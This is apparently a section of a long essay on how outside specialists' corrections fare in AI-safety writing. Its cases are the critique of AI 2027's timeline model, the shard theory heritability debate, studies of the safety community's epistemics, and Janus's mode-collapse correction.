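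The review does not show that wild predators limit their breeding for the good of their neighbours, though a reader of Yudkowsky's essay might take it as a refutation. It uses "support" in a limited sense. A study counts if it measured selection at more than one level, even if selection among individuals turned out to be stronger, as it did in several field studies. Some studies with negative results were also probably never published, according to the review. The beetles don't show such restraint in wild predators either, although one reader had already argued in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* that they proved group selection, since the groups did become small, whatever the method.

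Yudkowsky had already allowed for such findings. In the essay, he mentions that group selection later revived in a very different form, and in the comments under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* he agreed that it can be created in a laboratory. He was disputing the older claim that it routinely leads animals to make large sacrifices without any mechanism to enforce them. He wrote these passages in 2007, before the review, so he was not reinterpreting his argument in response to it.

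The review does contradict Yudkowsky's account of why biologists abandoned group selection. He wrote that observation mattered more than mathematics, because predators were not restraining themselves. Marín and colleagues say that biologists first rejected the theory because it seemed theoretically implausible, not because of evidence. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in *Tooby Edge on THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION* (2023), credits logic, mathematical models and empirical tests, and calls the result the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. Tooby and Marín's group are all specialists, but they are on opposite sides of a continuing dispute over what selection acts on, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as "a very active area of disagreement". An outsider can't settle that dispute by asking one biologist,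 but anyone can check the sentence about the larvae against the paper it cites.

Yudkowsky did revise the essay on another point. Readers had objected that many animals have few young so that they can look after each one better, and he added a paragraph distinguishing this from sacrifice for the group. As of August 2026, the sentence about cannibalism had not changed since 2007. An introduction to AI alignment published on LessWrong in January 2026 links to the essay.

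## Rebuilding a forecast from its equations and code: AI 2027

Anyone can run a forecast whose code is public, which they cannot do with an analogy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story of how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. One of its five research supplements used about 300 lines of simulation code to forecast when the AI ability that the story depends on would arrive. In June, titotal, the computational physicist who had criticised Yudkowsky on mirrors and proteins, published a long critique of that supplement after rebuilding its equations, running its model backwards and comparing its code with the written description.

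Not all the authors expected the story to come true on schedule. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the forecasters, explains that when the writing began, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought equally likely to prove too early or too late. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and his co-authors' were mostly later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

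### What went in and what came out

The supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that times people on programming tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. This method started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months.

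The forecasters also had to choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague chose six weeks. The program ran many times, each time drawing most of its inputs at random from ranges around the forecasters' best guesses, and reported the spread of dates. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

The second method started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. It then added time for abilities the benchmark does not test, and gave a median of December 2028. Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he thought factors the models left out would more often cause delays.

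### A curve that reaches infinity

In 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the next takes 0.9*T*, the one after that 0.81*T*, and *n* doublings take

*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10*T* and never exceeds it. With *T* = 4.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Written as a function of time in months, the horizon is

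*H*(*t*) = *H*₀(1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58),

where *H*₀ is the starting value. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. On a clock that started in spring 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. After that, the formula requires a fractional power of a negative number. When titotal asked it for the time horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The starting value does not affect the blow-up date and hardly affects the dates just before it. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. If today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, it would need 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they add only eight months on the accelerating curve. A Reddit user made this change in the published code, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The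 median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations without built-in acceleration took much longer.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published about half a year later, argues that the test changes one input when it should change two. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much longer doubling time. Moving the whole curve to the right would give the 15-nanosecond AI a first doubling of about 16 years. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the experiment exposed something wrong with the model, but pointed out that the forecasters had only started it at 15 minutes.

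This is a good answer to the nanosecond test. But the test also showed how much the forecast depends on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and the original model included no uncertainty in that number. If each doubling took 5% less time instead, the ten-year horizon would arrive 14 months later, a longer delay than making the starting value 60 billion times smaller would cause.

### What titotal found

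The table lists the main faults and the authors' answers, from their first reply in June 2025 and the longer response.

| Fault that titotal reported | Where it lay | The authors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The curve reaches infinity on the same date from any starting value | Equations | Rejected, since a lower start should bring a longer doubling time |
| The 10% had no range of uncertainty | Equations | Lifland's revised model, released that month, gave it one |
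| The assumed speed-up of research contradicts the forecasters' own estimates for past years | Equations, according to titotal; code, according to the authors | Accepted and fixed |
| The simulation did not produce the curve in the best-known graph | Published graph | Accepted, though the authors thought it a smaller matter |
| The simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores | Code and its description | Description clarified, benchmark later dropped |
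| The "exponential" simulations also accelerate | Description | Wording changed |
| One argument for the accelerating curve points the other way | Justification | Accepted and removed |
| The model has too many parameters for about eleven measurements | Justification | Rejected, since leaving a factor out also requires a guess about it |

The speed-up of research had the largest measured effect. The model also assumed that AI multiplies the pace of AI research, by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 (Lifland's estimate) once superhuman coders exist. When Titotal ran this part of the model back to earlier years, it implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. For years before that, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down.

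Titotal blamed an unjustified equation. The authors investigated and found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. Halfway through a simulation, it used the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The program had therefore been making researchers far too productive in the intermediate years. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. As with the theorem about shared information, the critic tested values that the authors had not tried. Here, the authors found the error only after titotal had shown them one of its effects.

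After the fix, the accelerating curve fitted METR's past measurements well, which the AI Futures Project admits was partly luck. But a good fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Titotal fitted it and a second curve to the same data, each with three adjustable numbers. In the first, each doubling of the time horizon takes 8.4% less time than the last. The second accelerates gently and never reaches infinity. The two are almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part and wrote that it would have fit in on their own blog.

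### The graph and the benchmark

The graph that most people saw showed a steep curve rising through METR's measurements. When new AI models came out, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted updated versions with the latest scores close to the curve, as early evidence for the forecast. Titotal found that the curve was only a sketch of the forecasting model. The graph's caption gave 15% where the simulation used 10%. The original version also placed one AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest, whose scores would have made the fit look worse.

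Lifland had planned to replace the sketch with a real simulation run but ran out of time before the deadline. Long after the critique, the authors discovered that the sketch had its own bug, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. They apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened their case, because a typical simulation run was lower than the sketch in 2025, so the new scores would have looked even better beside a real run. They are right about how fast the horizon was doubling. But they also acknowledge that the scores were mostly evidence about that, and little evidence about whether the doublings were getting shorter, which was what people disputed.

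The written description of the second method fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, the benchmark the method was named after, but the code did not use those scores. Instead, the forecasters typed in the date for matching the best experts by hand, and their most likely dates were about half a year earlier than the fitted curve's. They replied that the fit had informed their judgement. Titotal first accused them of leaving the typed-in dates out of the description, then found them in a table, withdrew the word "falsehood" and apologised. Titotal also argued that such fits are unreliable because, with no ceiling imposed, the curve levelled off at a score of about 0.5. This objection was also weak, because known solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0, which gave the forecasters reason to impose a higher ceiling.

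The two forecasters' estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder needs differed by a factor of about 100, yet they chose exactly the same number for a similar threshold in the second method, and nobody explained why. This worried Mowshowitz more than it worried titotal.

### Why the authors kept the curve

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a bounty programme they had advertised for critics. They first replied that titotal's critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might. Fixes from both critics, and a few of the authors' own, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, almost doubling the wait from publication from 28 months to 55. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

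The forecast date therefore depended on the errors, but a 30% chance still supports the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project calls the change substantial but normal for such a young field. It also mentions another group's well-known model, in which fixing one error moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030.

The authors kept the accelerating curve and said that they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI that beats human experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. METR had made the same argument, which is valid but doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is.

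The authors relied on a second argument for that. An AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but to go from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks it mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and those skills carry over from one long task to another. Lifland tested this against his own intuition by estimating how difficult various jumps in task length were before working out what the estimates implied. Each doubling came out 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. No single percentage fits both ranges, but he kept a constant one, now about 8%, because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

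Titotal replied to an earlier version of these arguments by following the original curve further. Near its end, the time horizon grows from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the curve is not supposed to include the help of AI doing research, which the model adds separately. Titotal asked what would make the AI so much more reliable. Skills that carry over between tasks are a possible answer, but no one has measured time horizons anywhere near that long.

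### Can a flawed forecast still guide decisions?

Titotal's deeper complaint was that people had changed their lives because of a toy model that looked like rigorous research. Titotal wrote that in physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching the data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, which would probably also be shaky, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

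Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the critique and accepted several of its points, including the backward argument and the speed-up that contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. But he objected to the standard titotal applied. Nobody can predict human affairs precisely enough to land on the moon, he wrote, but people still have to decide what to do, and the alternative to a rough model is usually a number somebody made up. He thought the criticisms changed the forecast's dates but not its basic picture. He answered "This is the peer! This is the review!" when the economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work belongs in journals.

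Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Ignoring AI means betting that it will arrive late, so the student may as well try to estimate the chance. A writer who works on AI governance added that the field may have no plans that work well whether AI arrives early or late. Perhaps someone who expects advanced AI within five years should work with the current government immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise first, and a compromise might do badly in either case. The writer also thought that saving less for a few years was a reasonable precaution even if AI came late.

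They are right that inaction is also a bet, but whether this model improved anyone's bets depends on whether it added information to the intuitions that went into it. One commenter thought that if the forecasters chose both the formula and its sensitive inputs by feel, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland answered that the modelling had changed their minds and was an important reason Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. But that model still contained the bug that made its forecast nine months too early. Lifland did better by distrusting the model. In August 2026 he wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that his personal median of 2030 now looked more right than the second method's December 2028.

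Titotal's charge that the presentation misled people was partly justified. The website's front page accurately said only that trends and other evidence "informed" the story, but the supplement had no prominent warning about how much it relied on judgement. Lifland said he hesitated to add one because outsiders might dismiss the work, and admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The supplement now says that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

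### A new model and new surprises

At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that addressed several of the criticisms. It no longer uses RE-Bench, and it simulates AI's effect on research in more detail. Its simulations start in 2012, so anyone can compare them with what happened, and a web page lets readers change the inputs and see the resulting curves. The model still uses the time horizon and the accelerating curve.

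The authors' forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo was now forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. In April he moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

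In August the group stopped relying mainly on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses": nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people strongly disagreed about the acceleration, which could change the forecast enormously. They conceded much of what titotal had said about the method, though not that the curve was wrong. They gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and some weight to a forecast from AI companies' revenue.

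A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is about 21 months. The formula never reaches infinity in a finite time, and the starting value has the effect one would expect, since halving today's gain adds exactly one doubling. But estimates of today's gain vary widely. In an Anthropic survey, employees' estimates of uplift averaged 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The lowest of these figures would lengthen the wait to 44 months. The new method resolves titotal's objection to the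 curve, but not the objection that the answer depends on judgement.

Less than three months later, the model turned out to be wrong in the other direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They listed possible reasons for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusions, and they invited corrections.

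One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figure. These runs are weak evidence for such an early date because they were rare and the model had just failed. Simpler extrapolations that do not depend on them gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several other prominent forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report, though many sceptics did not.

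Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but thinks forecasters are drawing too much from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). The report concerns the automation of AI research, not whether an AI that excels at research will soon surpass experts in everything else. People with longer timelines expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow that second step. The November update puts the chance of an AI that surpasses experts in every field before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

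Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, re-examined the time horizon using data that titotal did not have, from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons in the *AI 2027* story were more than a hundred times longer than those the two companies recorded, a gap of almost seven doublings. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are well specified, while everyday research is messier. The figures are strong evidence against the curve in the original graph as a description of real work, but weaker evidence against the November forecast, which depends mainly on how fast AI is improving.

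## What outside specialists contribute, and why some leave

Most of the critics in the earlier cases were regular forum users who knew the relevant science. In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology who was new to alignment research, criticised shard theory, an account of how human values form. He cited a large body of evidence about heredity, and the researchers who developed the theory answered him politely and at length, but much of the discussion was spent working out what they disagreed about.

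### Values learned from rewards

Quintin Pope, who later criticized the analogy with evolution, and Alex Turner, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had published the theory a month earlier. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions, created by past rewards and activated by certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, your brain's reward centre responds, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, you have a friendship shard.

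People who train AI can learn a lot from how complicated human values form if those values grow out of simple rewards in this way, but less if genes install them in detail. Pope and Turner therefore assumed that "most of the circuits in the brain are learned from scratch", meaning that they start out mostly random. They argued that because each person learns an abstract idea such as death separately, the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent it, and so cannot contain an instruction to connect those neurons to fear.

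Miller thought shard theory was close to the old doctrine that the mind begins as a blank slate. He cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 twin studies, covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 49%. For political values it is about 40%. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, whereas Miller expected shard theory to predict a fall as experience accumulates. He also thought the argument about death would wrongly imply that hearts can't evolve, since the genome has no access to a finished heart when building one. Selection keeps the genetic variants that build better hearts, and it could do the same for fears.

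### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences:

*h*² = Var(G) / Var(P).

Var(P) is the variance of the trait, the average squared distance from the mean, and Var(G) is the part of it due to genes.

Suppose the children in a town play basketball for three hours a week on average. Coaches prefer tall players, so genes for tallness add two hours and genes for shortness subtract two. Living near a court adds one hour, and living far from one subtracts one. If the four combinations are equally common, children play for 6, 4, 2 or 0 hours. The variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Genes contribute 4 of this and distance from a court contributes 1, so the heritability is 80%.

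None of these genes is specific to basketball. If the coaches chose players by lottery, the heritability would fall to zero even though the genes in the town stayed the same. If the town instead built a court in every neighbourhood, children would play for either six or two hours. The average would rise to four hours and the heritability to 100%, but a study of the differences between children would not detect the effect of the courts that caused the increase.

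Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the simplest formula doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 40%. Identical twins are about equally tall, so this method would count the effect of the coaches' preference for height as genetic.

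A low heritability figure is just as easy to misread. Genes build hands with five fingers, but many of the differences in adults' finger counts are due to accidents, which lowers the heritability. Similarly, a fear that evolution had built into everyone in the same form would barely show up in a twin study. Miller's figures are therefore good evidence that genes affect how people's values differ, but weak evidence about whether genes specify any value directly.

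Miller also misread his own evidence. He counted culture as part of the environment siblings share, and took that environment's small effect to mean that upbringing matters less than people think. A commenter pointed out that the studies he relied on nearly always compare people within one culture, so they cannot detect that culture's effect on everyone in it, just as the basketball study could not detect the effect of the courts.

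### Which points met

The comparison with a blank slate surprised Pope, who admitted that the explanation of the theory should have been clearer. His rough guess was that genes explain half the variation in any trait, including values. He said the theory was about how genes influence values, which they could do by changing what a person finds rewarding.

An example from Steven Byrnes directly answers Miller's point about age. Byrnes had taken part in the argument about wires, and his earlier writing on the brain had shaped shard theory. He imagined a girl whose genes would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but whose sheltered childhood might keep her from hearing any. As an adult she meets many more ideas and settles on the ones that suit her, so her genes show more in her opinions at forty than at ten. Pope compared this to an artificial agent, which acts at random before training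 and reflects its reward function only afterwards.

However, the answer makes the theory harder to test. Miller had welcomed shard theory as falsifiable, but Pope said it does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, the twin studies neither refute nor support the theory.

The two sides meant different things by "random". Miller cited brain scans and maps of gene activity showing genetic influence throughout the cortex. Machine learning researchers call a network randomly initialised even when its designer has chosen the layers, the connections between them and the spread of the random starting values, and Pope and Turner meant the word in that sense. They had originally written that the cortex is "(locally)" random, so they did not invent this meaning after the criticism, though a psychologist could easily miss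 how much the word in brackets mattered.

Pope also argued from the size of the genome, which has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or about six billion bits. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, put the capacity of an adult brain's synapses at about 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as much. A commenter objected that a short program can produce a very long output. It can, but the output will follow a pattern, so genes can lay down an enormous amount of regular wiring without being able to choose each connection independently. This did not contradict Miller, who said that nobody believes the genome lists every synapse, any more than it lists the position of every cell in the heart.

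Another commenter noticed that Miller had answered a claim about development with a fact about evolution. Both sides agreed that selection favours people who avoid dying, but Turner wanted to know what the selected genes do in a growing brain. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with an abstract fear of death or a desire for dollar bills, so those must develop some other way. Miller replied that jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and that such eyes encode a fear of death in a practical sense. Turner accepted that evolution produces adaptations like this, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death.

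Miller called this an argument from failure of imagination, since nobody can fully explain how genes build a finger either. He was right that our not seeing how genes could specify such a circuit doesn't establish that they can't, but he did not show that they do. Turner eventually wrote that the two seemed to agree on most points, although Miller had just warned against using the way genes build neural circuits to draw overly strong conclusions about what evolution can do.

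Miller had also wondered whether the assumption about random circuits was as basic as the authors made it look. Turner said that the theory's mechanism could work without the assumption, but that if it were false, he would suspect that evolution had found other complicated ways to shape values, and would trust the mechanism less. The authors' confidence therefore depended on the assumption, and an outsider could hardly have known this from the original essay.

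### What Miller brought and what he lacked

A LessWrong member had already raised twin studies as an objection in a comment on the original essay. Turner had answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, although our ancestors had little use for it and evolution probably did not build it in. Miller raised the same objection but added dozens of studies that nobody in the discussion had assembled, and a specialist's sense that theories of this type have usually failed. That sense is a good reason to check a theory, but it misled him here to the extent that the authors did not hold the view he thought he recognised.

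His most useful contribution to the theory may have been an aside. While describing his early research on how different kinds of learning evolve, he linked to an article on animals that learn their mate preferences from their parents. In this process, called imprinting, an innate mechanism attaches to something the animal has to learn. Shard theorists find it hard to explain how this happens in humans. Cannell found the article fascinating, and his best guess was that the brain uses a generalised form of imprinting.

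Miller lacked the context of the earlier discussions behind the essay. Byrnes compared the dispute to a game of telephone, because the qualifications Miller wanted were in Byrnes's earlier post but had become less prominent in shard theory. Byrnes also complained that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires", such as liking a particular river or neighbour. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each of those desires, whereas twin studies of values cover things like religion and politics. Miller also attributed one of the theory's arguments to "Quintin Trout", a blend of Pope's name and Turner's username, TurnTrout. He had warned readers that he was a newcomer and had probably misunderstood some of the material on AI.

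Others continued to check the theory against psychology. ErisApprentice (2024) found in *Shard Theory* that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied form of learning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local than it assumes. This criticism is about the mechanism, so accepting heritability would not answer it.

### Studies of the community

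Social scientists have begun to study AI safety as a community that produces knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the community's forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its method as ethnography, which means observing a group's practices.

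Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community" that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what she reads there, and then follows new research on the same forums. In this account, recruiting people and producing research strengthen each other. If they are right, many of the readers who might catch a borrowed error learned the subject from essays that contain it.

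The study aimed to describe one community in detail, and it deliberately left parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, mostly aside. It therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, or that its members ignore outsiders' corrections more often. The researchers also have a point of view. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports that their paper belonged to a special issue sharply critical of the AI industry's influence on research. Still, insiders make similar criticisms. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked its 17 experts about the community's mistakes, their answers included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument.

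*Epistemic Norms* draws a warning from the study about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers document their work so that outsiders can challenge it. Transformer gives an example of that reliance. Alex Altair, who runs the research group Dovetail, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. The Alignment Forum's moderators also want evidence that existing members trust a newcomer, and do not consider professional work on alignment enough. When someone shared Ahmed and colleagues' abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were a reader's complaint about being unable to find the main point, an apology, and a suggestion about formatting.

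*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The 32 technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those who study governance or AI's effects on society. One interviewee said it was hard even to connect experts on the human side of AI with the people who wanted them. Another thought that social scientists should approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation. The study recruited mainly through one conference that brings disciplines together, so the real divide may be wider than its figures suggest.

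### Why specialists stay away

Bo and colleagues also asked what keeps researchers from doing studies with human subjects. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while harm to careers and to publication prospects averaged about 1 each. These figures are only indirect evidence about forums, because running a study takes far longer than writing a comment. But an adequate criticism can also take a lot of work. Miller wrote about 6,000 words before answering any replies.

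In *Motivation gaps* (2024), titotal argues that someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason to write essays and prepare rebuttals. Someone who finds the argument weak can just do something else, and is unlikely to learn the jargon and spend dozens of hours on a post that most people will ignore. Titotal compares the two groups to missionaries, who go door to door, and atheists, who don't because they have nothing urgent to save anyone from. Titotal had learned the jargon and put in the hours, and did not think it had been a rational decision.

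A commenter disputed this, arguing that AI companies stand to make a great deal of money if nobody worries about catastrophe. Titotal had already conceded that money can close the gap, as oil companies' support for climate change denial shows. But a company gains little by paying a chemist to correct one sentence about proteins. Miller also fits titotal's account, since he took the danger from AI seriously and wanted alignment research to rest on an accurate view of human nature. If most specialists who take part are like him, we can infer little about whether an essay is sound from a shortage of expert objections.

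The evidence about professional credit is weaker. The low scores for career and publication effects suggest that such worries are not widespread, but everyone surveyed already worked on AI safety or ethics, so the survey missed people who had left for the sake of their careers. Some who stayed did feel pressure. One woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with human subjects because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. This evidence also doesn't show what a biologist gains or loses by correcting a forum post.

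Votes do not seem to have stopped titotal from posting. On a list of titotal's LessWrong posts, the rewritten introduction to quantum physics has 119 points, and an essay arguing that most smart and skilled people are outside the community has 112. The article on proteins has a lower score, but it is still positive. However, titotal is only one persistent author, and a newcomer whose first correction gets a negative score may never write another.

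The evidence on tone is only anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. The nanoelectronics researcher who gave up on the brain-efficiency thread had become exasperated at repeating one objection. Miller thanked Pope and Turner for being friendly and constructive. Titotal found the effective altruism community generally lovely, but said that writing criticism had at times harmed titotal's mental health. Critics can also be harsh. A commenter on titotal's *A new intro to quantum physics with the math fixed* (2023) liked the new explanation but objected that titotal treated Yudkowsky's mistake as a sin. Titotal declined to apologise, replying that the original was misinforming people.

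Titotal also claims that elementary errors drive informed readers away, because a chemist who sees a false statement about proteins will stop trusting the rest. The best support comes from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer. Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to place its users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know least and are most confident. But one of those claims, that AIs will be rational agents, is closer to a disputed theory than to an elementary error. The protein case also supplied counterexamples, since some of the chemists who read the disputed sentence stayed to argue, and not all of them took titotal's side.

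Readers who leave in disgust do not usually comment first, so the threads over-represent tolerant readers. Neither Ahmed's team nor Bo's set out to question people who had stopped reading. Researchers could learn more by giving one group of chemists an essay with the sentence about static cling and another group the same essay with titotal's accurate version of that sentence, then recording how many in each group finish it.

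## Whether a correction reaches the original's readers

Even when a specialist convinces the author that a claim is wrong, most of the essay's readers may still believe it. Some never reopen the essay, and others know it only from a summary. An author or critic can publish a correction in several ways, each reaching different people.

| Route | Who sees it | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in the text | Everyone who opens the page afterwards, usually without knowing that anything changed | Everyone who read the old wording |
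| Notice at the top | Everyone who opens the page afterwards | Earlier readers, and people who follow a link to a passage further down |
| Comment | People who read that far down, on that copy of the essay | Readers of other copies, and most people who stop at the end of the essay |
| Separate post | People who visit the forum that week, including some who read the original | Later readers of the original, unless it links to the correction |
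| New version | People who follow a link to it | People whose links and citations lead to the old version |

When a post is on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, each copy has its own comments, so someone who reads one copy may miss a refutation posted on the other. Nobody can edit an email already sent to LessWrong's mailing list. A recorded narration keeps the old wording until someone records it again, and its listeners don't see the comments. Quotations in other people's essays last longest, because only those people can change them.

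### A model that never had the training

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) is a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

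Janus compared two OpenAI models. The first, davinci, had only learned to predict text. The second, text-davinci-002, had also been trained to follow instructions. It kept giving nearly the same answers to a given question. When Janus asked it whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% confidence in each successive word. If Janus changed the reply halfway through, the model usually returned to the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus called this mode collapse, a term from earlier work on image generators, and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

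But text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. Janus learned this from several sources and announced it on 19 November, eleven days after the date on the post. OpenAI later published the method it had used, which it calls FeedME. It had trained the model to imitate answers written by people and answers from other models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy a fixed set of good examples, whereas in RLHF it produces its own answers and learns from their scores.

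Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people for months, and thanked people at OpenAI and Anthropic in the post for useful discussions. In the correction, Janus admits to perhaps treating silence from people who seemed likely to know as confirmation. OpenAI also made the mistake easy by using the name InstructGPT in its research paper for models trained with RLHF, then selling differently trained models under the same name. A side note in an OpenAI blog post mentioned a "similar but slightly different training method", but Janus found it only while writing the correction.

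### What Janus did about it

Janus used three of the routes in the table, cutting the last three words from the title, adding a long notice at the top with an apology for helping to spread the misinformation, and publishing *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) as a separate post to give the news a "signal boost". Janus left the body of the original unchanged and asked readers to mentally substitute "mystery method" wherever it attributed this model's behaviour to RLHF.

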